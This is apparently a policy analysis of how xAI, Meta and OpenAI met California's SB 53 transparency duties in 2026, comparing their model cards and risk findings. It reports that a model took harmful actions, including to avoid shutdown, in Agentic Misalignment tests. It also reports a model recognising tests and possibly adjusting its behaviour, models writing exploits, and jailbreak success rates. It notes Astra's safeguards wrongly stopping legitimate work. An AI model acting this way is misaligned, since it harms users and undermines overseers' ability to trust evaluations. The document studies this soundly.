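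xAI gave weaker reasons for its conclusions about dangerous abilities. Grok 4.20 solved 53 per cent of the Cybench challenges without guidance, up from 43 per cent for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model did not substantially increase cybersecurity risk because it did not exceed the current frontier. That comparison cannot show that a level of ability is safe, because the frontier moves whenever another company releases a stronger model. In biology, xAI wrote that the model did worse than people on questions about genetic cloning, but its own table shows the model scoring 67 per cent against a human baseline of 60 per cent.

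Its overall conclusion was also relative: with safeguards, Grok 4.20 did not pose significantly more risk than earlier generations. Microsoft, which sells access to models from many developers, had tested one of those earlier models, Grok 4. Microsoft's *Grok 4* product page described it as "less aligned" than the other models the company had evaluated and offered directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. That finding came from a distributor deciding how to describe a product, and it does not carry over to Grok 4.20, which improved on several measures. But it makes the comparison with earlier generations less reassuring. Item 10 covers outside evaluators' part in the developer's own assessments, so findings like Microsoft's need not appear in any transparency report.

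xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to test its refusals, with a focus on catastrophic risk, and to look for deception and scheming. It did not name the evaluators, say how many hours they worked or report what they found. Even so, this counts as an entry under item 10, and the Grok 4.5 card has none.

### What SpaceXAI reported about Grok 4.5

Grok 4.5's strongest result on dangerous ability was in cybersecurity. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce crashes and build working exploits for known software flaws. With its safeguards switched off, Grok 4.5 scored 80.4 per cent, against 73.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SpaceXAI wrote that this ability was most useful to defenders and less suited to complete attacks. It may be right, but the card includes no test of a complete attack, such as the simulated networks that OpenAI and Anthropic use. HackerBench, the company's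 own set of linked hacking tasks, could have supplied some evidence, but SpaceXAI reported only how often models agreed to requests they should refuse (7.8 per cent for Grok 4.5 and 25 per cent for GPT-5.5), not how well Grok carried out the tasks.

SpaceXAI described the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry as "solid but sub-threshold". It did not state the threshold, and no published framework gives one, so readers cannot check the claim. The December version sets a limit on answers to restricted questions, which tests refusals, and the June version refers to risk tiers without listing them. The company may have undisclosed internal limits.

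The scores do not obviously support it either. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5 per cent on the VCT, up from 54 for Grok 4.20. The April card included a human baseline of 22 per cent, but the July card omitted the baselines. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 56 per cent on virology questions of this kind, and Anthropic treated it as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. The two companies may have run the test differently, and Anthropic relied on much more than one score. Still, SpaceXAI's model scored higher, and the company reached a less cautious verdict without explaining the difference.

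SpaceXAI said that the results indicated limited help "for an already-trained actor". That leaves out people with some education but no expertise, who worry other developers most and would benefit more from a model that can troubleshoot laboratory work. SB 53 also covers expert-level assistance, which helps non-experts most.

The safeguards performed well on the company's own tests. The model complied with 0.73 per cent of forbidden requests under jailbreak attack. It refused 97.9 per cent of dangerous biology queries and 96.7 per cent of chemistry ones, which would meet the old limit of 1 in 20 if the tests were the same. SpaceXAI does not state how many jailbreaks it tried, how long anyone spent devising them or whether outsiders took part. An average over a prepared set of attacks is also different from a determined person's chance of finding one that works, which the British testers measured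 with GPT-5.3-Codex.

This card has no section on loss of control. The closest tests are in a chapter on behaviour, where the model scored 0.67 per cent for dishonesty on a version of MASK and showed almost no sycophancy, rarely giving up a correct answer to please a user. The fall in dishonesty from 27 per cent does not measure an improvement, because SpaceXAI had changed MASK's grading so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying. The sabotage audit from April does not reappear.

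SpaceXAI tested whether Grok 4.5 could automate parts of AI research, including training and evaluating new versions of itself. It presented that ability as a reason to use the model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic treat it as a possible danger and set thresholds for it.

These omissions are a problem under item 8. The June framework requires SpaceXAI to evaluate loss of control, one of its four risk areas, before release. If SpaceXAI did so for Grok 4.5, the card should summarise the evaluation; if it did not, it broke its own framework, which is a separate violation. SpaceXAI's best defence is that the December framework still governs in California. That version gives honesty and sycophancy as its example measures for loss of control, and the card reports both.

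### The revisions of July and August

SpaceXAI issued a second version of its *Model Card* (2026) on 20 July, six days after the first, without listing the changes. Most of the additions concerned marketing: tests of circuit design and 3D modelling, another coding benchmark, and more scores for rival models. The figures for Grok's own dangerous abilities and refusals stayed the same, but two changes affect how to read them.

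The first version had shown Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 0 per cent on CyberGym, with a note that Anthropic's models had refused the task. The revision used scores from other companies' system cards, with safeguards off where possible. Opus 4.8 rose to 78.1 per cent, and SpaceXAI added Mythos 5 at 83.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6. Grok 4.5 fell from first place in the chart to third. Its score is more useful than its rank for judging catastrophic risk, because it was within four points of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released without full safeguards only to vetted partners.

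SpaceXAI also changed its account of the biology tests. In the first version, it wrote that it had run the multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge with its release safeguards on. In the second, it wrote that it had run all the biology and chemistry tests without safeguards unless stated otherwise. The scores were identical in both versions, 90.9 per cent in biology and 87.3 per cent in chemistry, so one of the descriptions was wrong. A score with safeguards on could understate what the model knows.

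The revision seems to have introduced an error too. It changed Grok 4.5's reported accuracy on a web-research test from 85.3 to 38.4 per cent, and Opus 4.8's from 84.8 to 40.7. The new figures match those for an unrelated database test in the same card. In August SpaceXAI published the original figures again.

SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 was more careful in form. It opens with a changelog that lists corrections to four sets of results, including those on harmful cyber requests, self-harm and honesty, but omits the original figures. SpaceXAI named its framework this time and claimed the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds on dangerous knowledge. The June framework, the latest known version, has no numerical thresholds, so this claim is no easier to check than the "sub-threshold" claim in July.

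The August card has more on outside testing but again lacks detail where it matters most. SpaceXAI gave unnamed evaluators an unrestricted version of the model and reported that they had corroborated its own cyber findings. It thanked 14 partners by name, nearly all for benchmarks of coding, office work or engineering. The exception was Scale AI, which tested refusals on radiological and nuclear weapons. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), published on 1 September, almost three weeks after the model's release, reported tests by LatchBio in which Grok 4.6 was the best of the models tested at refusing disguised biological hazards.

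The card still has no section on loss of control, though it describes an experiment in which SpaceXAI told an early version of Grok 4.6 to speed up the software that runs it. In five hours the model worked through 297 possible changes and submitted seven, of which three are now in use on the live service. The gains were small, 1.5 and 3.1 per cent on two measures of speed. When a model rewrites part of its own production system, readers would want to know about sabotage and oversight, which xAI had covered in April.

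### Can a late card comply?

The Act requires a developer to publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying the model. SpaceXAI deployed Grok 4.5 on 8 July, when it began selling access, so on an ordinary reading a card published on 14 July missed the deadline. No court is known to have interpreted the deadline, so the question is not settled law.

SpaceXAI could rely on the merger clause, which sets no time limit and deems a developer compliant with the whole "applicable paragraph", including its deadline. Read literally, the clause means a card satisfies the duty whenever it is published. The company could also argue that courts should hesitate to penalize conduct that a statute's wording seems to excuse.

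Oddly, though, this reading would require a developer that wrote a separate two-page report to publish it by launch day, but would let one that used a model card wait a year. Nothing in the Act's findings suggests that the legislature intended to give developers an open-ended extension for using the longer document.

The drafting history also counts against the literal reading. The legislature dropped the cure for late documents from the July 2025 draft, and the literal reading would restore it for every developer that issues a card, without the limits that normally come with a cure period.

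Another problem for SpaceXAI is that the Grok 4.5 card lacks contact details, a list of languages and any account of outside evaluators, and the merger clause does not excuse missing items. The launch post and other pages on the company's site fill some of the gaps, such as the release date. But the clause refers to one larger document, and no known page contained the four risk summaries on 8 July.

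Grok 4.20 raises a different question, whether a public beta counts as deployment. The Act exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. A company can argue that a beta qualifies because the company uses it to collect feedback and fix faults, and warns users that the product is unfinished. In its December framework, xAI had even described Grok's presence on the social network X as an example of evaluating use "in real-world environments".

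If that argument were enough, every release would be exempt, because every developer learns from its users. The exemption has to depend on the primary purpose of the access, and the label matters little. People who open a consumer app to ask questions or write code are using the product, even if xAI learns from them. A small trial with selected testers who report faults would qualify more easily. By 7 April, xAI described Grok 4.20 as publicly available, without calling that access a test.

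A six-day delay would probably count as a less serious violation than publishing nothing, and the Act ties its penalty to severity. But the model card was missing while customers were deciding whether to build on the model and when outside researchers were most likely to examine it.

### The lawsuit over California's training-data law

While xAI was declaring its compliance with SB 53, it was fighting another California disclosure law in court. Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. In late December 2025 xAI sued Attorney General Bonta in federal court, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech and takes xAI's trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026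 a district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, but did not finally decide whether it is constitutional.

xAI filed a disclosure anyway, as an attachment to the December framework. It wrote that it had trained Grok on public internet data, data from third parties, users and contractors, and data it generated itself, in amounts of "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). It named no data set or supplier. If this is enough to satisfy AB 2013, the burden on trade secrets looks small. If it is not, the lawsuit matters more to the company.

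SpaceXAI has since also published a *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) for Europe, and updated it on 12 August to cover Grok 4.6. The summary follows a form that breaks down the size and content of the training data by type. Its publication makes it harder to argue that any public description of this kind would destroy the value of the company's secrets, though a developer may object to one government's demand and accept another's, particularly since the First Amendment does not bind the European Union.

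The First Amendment claim could affect SB 53 because both laws require companies to publish information about their models. American courts usually treat compelled commercial disclosures, such as food labels, leniently if they are factual, uncontroversial and reasonably related to a legitimate public interest. For other disclosures, the state has to meet a much stricter test. If xAI won a broad ruling that the stricter test applies to a developer's account of how it built its model, other developers could cite it to challenge the release reports SB 53 requires.

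The eleven items would not be equally exposed to a legal challenge. A release date or a list of languages is close to a product label. The four risk summaries require a developer to publish its judgement on whether its product could contribute to mass death, and that judgement is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. California has lost a similar case to another of Musk's companies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a state law that made social networks report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because the law probably compelled them to take positions on contested subjects.

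California would have better arguments for SB 53 than for either of those laws. The Act lets each developer write its own framework and describe its findings in its own words, so the state is not supplying the categories the way it did in the social-media law. Preventing mass casualties is also a weightier interest than informing people about training data. The trade-secret claim would be the hardest to apply to SB 53, which expressly allows developers to redact trade secrets.

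## Meta's Muse Spark: what was published across three versions

On 8 April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models from Meta Superintelligence Labs. It runs the company's chatbot, Meta AI. Meta's safety report on the model has more than 150 pages, compared with 22 for SpaceXAI's first card on Grok 4.5, but it too is dated after the launch. Meta then updated the model three times in five months, and only the first update is known to have come with a new risk assessment.

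| Version | Release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Safety & Preparedness Report, dated 28 April |
| Contemplating mode | Gradually, after 8 April | Its own Safety & Preparedness Report |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Evaluation Report, dated 9 July |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | By 5 August | None known |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | An evaluation report on benchmarks; no risk summary known |

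### Twenty days without a full report

Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), made the model available to the public immediately. The version of the post online in late May referred readers to the safety report for full results, but Built In's *Muse Spark Is Meta's Biggest AI Bet Yet*, written after the launch, called the report "upcoming". Meta most likely published the report on 28 April and then edited the post, though it may instead have replaced an earlier version of the report on that date.

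If the report did come late, Meta has a defence that SpaceXAI lacked. The Act requires summaries, and Meta's launch post contains short ones. The post names the areas of risk tested, states Meta's conclusion, describes an outside evaluator's findings and lists the main safeguards. If those paragraphs were online on 8 April, Meta could argue that it provided the four risk summaries on time.

The post's weak point is its summary of results, which omits the most important finding. Meta wrote in the post that Muse Spark, given how it was being deployed, fell "within safe margins across all frontier risk categories we measured". In the report, Meta wrote that, without safeguards, the model had probably reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. The two statements are consistent because the first describes the risk after safeguards.

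It is also uncertain whether the Act covers Muse Spark, because Meta does not disclose the model's training compute. Meta claims that its new methods can match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing power, but that does not show how much Meta used in total.

### The eleven items in the April report

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is a standalone safety report rather than a model card. Its opening sections summarise the findings and explain the decision to release. They refer throughout to Meta's own framework and do not mention SB 53 or California. The table covers those sections.

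| No. | Item | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Website | Links to pages on Meta's AI site |
| 2 | Means of contact | The e-mail address of a named researcher |
| 3 | Release date | Only the date of the report, 20 days after launch |
| 4 | Supported languages | No list, though Meta tested content safety in a range of languages |
| 5 | Kinds of output | No list; Meta calls the model "natively multimodal" |
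| 6 | Intended uses | To run Meta AI |
| 7 | General restrictions | A short account of the policy on what the model must refuse |
| 8 | Summary of risk assessments | Tests on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control |
| 9 | Results | A rating in each area, before and after safeguards where they differ |
| 10 | Third-party evaluators | Apollo Research and Gray Swan, and an unnamed team of human testers |
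| 11 | Other steps under the framework | Safeguards, monitoring, protection of the model's weights and internal approval |

Like OpenAI's February card, the report covers the four summaries well but is weak on basic facts. For example, xAI's eight-page card for Grok 4.20 is clearer about which languages its model supports. Meta does give a contact address, which OpenAI and Google did not, but it belongs to one employee, and the July report names a different employee.

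### What Meta reported about catastrophic risk

Meta assessed the model under the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it published on launch day. Meta rates each model's risk as "critical", "high", or "moderate or lower". A model is high risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a "threat scenario", a specific route to a catastrophe. Meta can release such a model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

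For chemical and biological weapons, the scenarios lead to three outcomes:

- **CB-1:** people with low or moderate skills obtain weapons of low or medium impact.
- **CB-2:** highly skilled groups obtain high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones.
- **CB-3:** highly skilled groups develop biological weapons with new capabilities.

Anthropic uses two of the same labels differently. Its CB-2 concerns new weapons, which Meta puts under CB-3.

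Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would contribute to at least one scenario. The model scored 49.7 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Meta considered its laboratory knowledge substantially above that of human experts. On Meta's tests of obstacles an attacker would have to overcome, it scored 66.7 per cent for chemical threats and 50 per cent for biological ones. An unnamed model with freely downloadable weights did about as well, scoring 53.3 and 56.3 per cent respectively.

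The decision to release therefore depended on the safeguards, mainly refusals and monitoring for persistent misuse. Meta withheld some details, saying that disclosure would weaken the protection. The deployed system refused 98 per cent of requests in a biology test, compared with 95.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4 per cent for GPT-5.4. The comparison favours Meta because it tested its own model with the full protections of the Meta AI app, but tested its rivals' models through their APIs, without any extra filters in their apps.

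Persistent attackers were a greater problem. An automated attacker that adapted over several turns got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules in 44.6 per cent of cases, compared with 37.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 per cent for Opus 4.6. The test covered many kinds of harmful request and left out the app's additional protections, so the figure does not measure how often the biology safeguards fail. But a high refusal rate for plain requests is weak evidence that the model will resist someone who keeps trying.

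Meta rated the risk from cyberattack as moderate or lower even before safeguards. Muse Spark solved 65.4 per cent of the Cybench challenges, compared with 93 per cent for Opus 4.6. It solved none of the long attack scenarios in another test.

Meta also rated loss of control as moderate, though the evidence supported this rating less clearly. Agentic Misalignment tests whether a model acting for a user will do harm, for instance to avoid being shut down. Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7 per cent of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 never did. Meta argued that the model lacked the combination of abilities and tendencies needed to get past its controls, and that being deployed as a chatbot did not yet give it the freedom the test assumed.

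Apollo Research tested a near-final version and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen, meaning the model often recognised that it was being tested. The model called some scenarios "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should therefore behave honestly. In a follow-up, Meta found signs that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 tests, none on dangerous abilities. The model mentioned being tested in 19.8 per cent of samples from public benchmarks but only 2 per cent of samples from Meta's internal benchmarks. Meta concluded that the problem should not block the release, but acknowledged that behavioural tests cannot rule out a model sophisticated enough to make its results look credible.

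Meta's Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang and its Director of Alignment and Risk set the risk ratings after consulting the legal, policy and compliance teams. In its framework, Meta promises to publish the reasons for each release decision and the time and access that outside evaluators received. California's legislators removed similar requirements from the July 2025 draft of SB 53, but if this document counts as Meta's framework under the Act, those promises bind Meta. The April report explains why Meta released the model, but its summary does not say how long Apollo had to test it.

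Meta wrote in the report that it was offering Muse Spark only through its own products, "without an API". It therefore postponed a full assessment of CB-3 and treated attacks through connected tools as a problem for future deployments. But Meta had announced a private API preview for selected users in the launch post. Meta might say that the preview was mainly for evaluation, and so exempt, or that it had not yet begun, but the report's summary does not discuss the preview.

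After a preliminary assessment, Meta also gave early versions of the model to a small percentage of its users before the launch. Companies often run such trials to compare versions of a product, so Meta has a better claim to the evaluation exemption than xAI had for a public beta. Its claim is still open to question, because the users were using the chatbot as usual rather than evaluating it.

### Muse Spark 1.1: a new assessment on the day of release

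*Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reported the release of version 1.1 on 9 July. The update replaced the earlier model in Meta AI. Meta also opened it to outside developers through a public preview of its new API (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*). Developers could now connect the model to their own tools and run it as an agent.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) bears the same date as the release. Meta based its assessment on the API, reasoning that this was the riskiest way of offering the model. The main change was in cybersecurity, where Meta could no longer rule out high risk without safeguards:

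| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100 |
| CyberGym, on known software flaws | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 |
| CyScenarioBench, on long attack scenarios | 0 | 0.5 | 26.0 |

Meta gave the higher rating even though its model trailed GPT-5.5 on every test and almost always failed the long scenarios. SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.5 a day earlier with a CyberGym score of 80.4 per cent and no rating for cyber risk.

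Meta kept the high rating for biology and chemistry and again concluded that safeguards brought the remaining risk to moderate or lower in every area. Harmful actions in the Agentic Misalignment test fell from 47.7 to 1.1 per cent, and the success rate of the automated jailbreak test also fell sharply, to 0.5 per cent. The fall in harmful actions is not good news if the model behaved well because it recognised the test, a possibility Apollo had raised about its predecessor.

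Meta had postponed its full assessment of CB-3 until a wider deployment, and the public API was one. In its July summary, Meta listed CB-3 again but gave a determination only for CB-1 and CB-2. The newer model scored 55.2 per cent on a set of biological design tasks, one of the tests relevant to CB-3. This was higher than the first model's score, but the size of the increase is unclear because Meta reported that earlier score as 46.2 per cent in April and 39.2 per cent in July.

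Meta relied on the April report for some of its methods, as Google did with its older documents. It also referred readers there for its tests of the obstacles attackers face, which it had run on the first model. But the July report has new scores for Muse Spark 1.1 in every area of risk, so readers do not have to infer them from an older model's scores.

In the July report, Meta also added a chapter of general benchmarks on coding, health and reasoning, which brought the standalone safety report close to a system card. The new title drops the word "safety".

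### When does an update need a new report?

The Act leaves it to each large developer to say when a modification is substantial. In its framework, Meta promises a preparedness report for each release "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which is looser than the Act's deadline. It lists four occasions, to apply "as appropriate":

- It releases a model that it has trained from scratch.
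- It makes a significant update that uses substantially more computing power, or that crosses a risk threshold.
- It makes significant changes that materially increase abilities in the areas of catastrophic risk, for example by adding tools or software for running agents.
- It considers a report appropriate for another reason, such as new regulation.

For the computing test, Meta compares an update with the total computing used for the last version that had a published report. This is sensible because a company cannot avoid a report by dividing one large update into several small ones. Outsiders cannot apply the test, though, because Meta publishes none of the totals.

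Two of the releases clearly meet these criteria. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a mode in which several agents work on a problem in parallel. Meta ran a selection of the tests and kept the same risk ratings. Version 1.1 qualified both because it added new tools and because it may have crossed the cyber threshold. Meta treated both releases as needing a new assessment, though it does not use the phrase "substantially modified" in these summaries.

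Version 1.2 is the hard case. In *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, posted on 5 August, Willison (2026) quoted Meta as saying that it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" and had trained the model together with Muse Code, its new coding agent. Meta lists agent software and tools for running code among its examples of changes that call for a report. Coding skill is also closely related to hacking skill, and Meta says in the framework that it typically tests for cyber risk once a model codes well enough.

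Meta's best answer is that the July report already covered the risk. That report assumed developers would connect the model to their own agents, and it rated cyber risk as high before safeguards. A better coding model would then keep the same rating and safeguards unless it approached the critical level. This is a reasonable argument for publishing a short report but a weaker one for publishing none, because readers cannot tell whether Meta checked. If 1.2 met the criteria and the Act covers the model, the missing report would breach both the Act's release duty and Meta's framework.

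There is less evidence on version 1.3. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), a developer blog article that drew on an evaluation report from Meta, described how the company had chosen and run its benchmarks. The article did not mention any risk ratings, though Meta's report may have contained them, as the July one did. According to the article, 1.3 made large gains over 1.2, and Meta had designed it for long tasks with many tools.

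Meta made the existing reasoning modes available immediately but held back the most intensive one, "max", saying it would follow after more safety testing. Yet the scores in its launch chart came from max, so customers saw the mode's performance before Meta had finished testing its safety. Contemplating, another mode for harder reasoning, had its own report, and by that precedent max should get one too.

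### The delay that Zuckerberg described

In September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited the delay as evidence that the industry did not need a general slowdown. The summaries and governance sections of the April and July reports mention no delay. The closest match among Meta's known announcements is the postponement of max, but that delayed one mode, not a model launch.

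None of the eleven items expressly covers a delay, though item 11, on other steps taken to fulfil the framework, would apply if Meta postponed the release because its framework required it. Publishing the reasons for a delay would be useful to outsiders, because a test result serious enough to stop a launch shows where the company's limits are in practice. Meta's framework comes closer to requiring this than the Act does, since Meta commits in it to giving the rationale for deployment decisions in each area of risk.

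## OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: reports for models released in stages

Companies increasingly release their strongest models in stages, first to chosen partners and later to everyone. Partner access counts as deployment under SB 53 unless it is mainly for development or evaluation, so the report is usually due when the first partner gets access, even if the public release comes weeks later.

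A company that waits until the public launch to publish its report may leave its partners without one, as Google may have done for 13 days with Gemini 4 Argon. If the company publishes when partners get access, testing often continues and the report goes out of date. The Act requires a second report at the public launch only if the developer has substantially modified the model in between.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in stages and published a system card on the first day both times.

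| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 opens to a small group of partners, with a preview card |
| June | METR publishes its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public, with a full card |
| 6 August | OpenAI updates the GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT, with a separate card |
| 7 August | OpenAI warns that it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra |
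| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Astra opens to the first organisations, with a card |
| 28 September | The UK AI Security Institute publishes its own figures on Astra |

### GPT-5.6: one card for the partners and another for the public

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Before the launch, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the models' abilities, and the government asked it to start with a limited preview. OpenAI complied but wrote in its announcement that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders.

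A federal request does not suspend a duty under state law, so the Act still applied to the preview. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) the same day the preview launched, so it did not need to argue that the preview was mainly evaluation. That argument would have been weak. OpenAI did plan to go on testing with its partners, but it chose them as trusted users and called the event a launch.

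That card already rated all three models in the three areas that OpenAI tracks. They were High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. Sol and Terra could find software flaws and build parts of an attack, but in tests they could not carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target without human help. OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-5.6 rarely went beyond users' requests, but did so more often than GPT-5.5. The company had used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks and said it would continue them during the preview.

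OpenAI promised an updated card for the general release and published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, with the same ratings. The public had 13 days to read about the models before it could use them. During that time, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the preview card in *GPT-5.6*. He called it a light read that lacked much of what Anthropic's cards contain, but thought it gave a clear and consistent picture of a model well ahead of GPT-5.5 and short of Anthropic's Mythos. An advantage of tying the deadline to the first partner's access is that critics can find problems in a report while the company still has time to act on them.

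Four weeks later OpenAI replaced some of the models in ChatGPT and issued a third card, *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026). Users of its coding tool Codex stayed on the July versions, so for a time the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two different models. The card distinguishes them by month of release. Meta, by contrast, released Muse Spark 1.2 at about the same time with no known safety report.

The Hugging Face attack took place between 11 and 13 July, days after the general release. The Act did not require OpenAI to revise the July card afterwards, because a transparency report only has to be accurate about the model at release.

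### From the August warning to the September rollout

OpenAI began publishing risk information about Astra four weeks before any customer had the model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. On 18 August it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which linked the Astra evidence and the Hugging Face attack to tighter safeguards during training. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it wrote that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold.

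SB 53 required none of these posts, because OpenAI had not yet deployed the model, but the Act's ban on misleading statements still applied to them.

On 1 September OpenAI declined to say when the broadly available version would arrive, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The rollout began two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the first users were organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cyber defenders. Fortune (2026) described them as a limited set of enterprise customers that included Daybreak members. On either account they were customers, so a report was due on 3 September. OpenAI's launch post promised paying ChatGPT users and API developers access "over the coming days", as quoted in Willison's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

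The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day the first customers got the model, so a full report existed that day. Outside testers had used earlier versions, but that did not count as deployment. The date does not show whether the card went online before the first customer logged in, and outsiders would find it hard to detect a gap of a few hours.

Astra is also one of the few models of 2026 that the Act almost certainly covers. Axios reported that OpenAI said it had used more than 100,000 GPUs in its largest training run yet. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, a rough figure for current hardware, the run would have passed the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

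### The eleven items in Astra's documents

OpenAI published a short *Safety overview* (2026) alongside the card. It has seven points, and its text is nearly the same as the card's opening section. The table compares only the overview and the card because the August posts and *Path to Astra* appeared before the release and mainly concerned cybersecurity.

| No. | Item | System card | Safety overview |
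|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Website | No entry, but on an OpenAI site | The same |
| 2 | Means of contact | Not found | Not found |
| 3 | Release date | 3 September, with the words "Today, we are releasing" | The same |
| 4 | Supported languages | Not found | Not found |
| 5 | Kinds of output | No list; text and code can be inferred | No list |
| 6 | Intended uses | No list; discusses coding, office work and cyber defence | No list; mentions browsing and workplace tasks |
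| 7 | General restrictions | A ban on malicious use, and limits on cyber and biology requests | Stricter refusals for users flagged as high risk |
| 8 | Summary of risk assessments | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement, and the model's own conduct | Cybersecurity and the model's own conduct |
| 9 | Results | A rating in each tracked area, with scores | The cyber rating only |
| 10 | Third-party evaluators | Five named bodies and four unnamed companies | "External jailbreak testing", with no names |
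| 11 | Other steps under the framework | Safeguards, internal controls and the approval process | Safeguards and internal controls |

No single document contains all eleven items. The system card comes closest, but it lacks a contact address and a list of languages, which OpenAI could add in two lines of text. The GPT-5.3-Codex card from seven months earlier had the same gaps.

The safety overview gives Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity but omits OpenAI's High rating for it in biology and chemistry, so the overview alone would be a poor basis for items 8 and 9.

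The card's relation to OpenAI's statutory framework is also unclear. Since May, OpenAI's framework for SB 53 has been the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the company rated Astra under the older Preparedness Framework and did not mention SB 53 in the card. No known document for Astra is titled "Safety and Security Model Report", the newer framework's name for the Act's transparency report. The ratings probably serve both frameworks, since their cyber tiers are similar, but readers have to assume this.

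The same uncertainty affects the Midas Project's September complaint that OpenAI released Astra without promised risk assessments, including one for loss of control. The card has long chapters of evidence on whether Astra obeys restrictions, deceives users and acts beyond its instructions. OpenAI also treats unauthorised action by the model, along with misuse, as one of two routes to serious cyber harm. The card reaches conclusions on biology and cybersecurity, but it gives no separate rating for loss of control. The closest it comes to a verdict is OpenAI's statement that the results make it "confident in still deploying this model".

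### The first Critical rating

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex a High rating only as a precaution. In less than four weeks, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out that Astra was Critical to believing that it was.

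The main evidence came from supervised trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, but offered no ideas. The model broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained higher privileges on a well-defended operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI notified the makers of the affected software and withheld the product names because some systems might still be unpatched.

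Benchmarks showed a wide gap between Astra and its predecessor:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, 22 targets | 1 | 10 |
| SRE-Bench, on analysing programs without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber, 226 challenges on real products | 34 | 86 |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench, 10 long scenarios, solved at least once | 6 | 9 |

Astra also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test built on known flaws, but OpenAI cautioned that the model had probably seen some of them in training. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra succeeded on 31.5 per cent of it.

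The evidence for the rating is mixed. Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own trials covered one browser and one operating system in detail, whereas the threshold refers to many systems. The rating is still reasonable, because a company that waited for proof across many critical systems would get it too late, and rating a model too high mostly causes inconvenience.

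Axios reported that Astra's safeguards may mistake customers' legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work is unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may be able to review the flagged action, but in the API the task ends.

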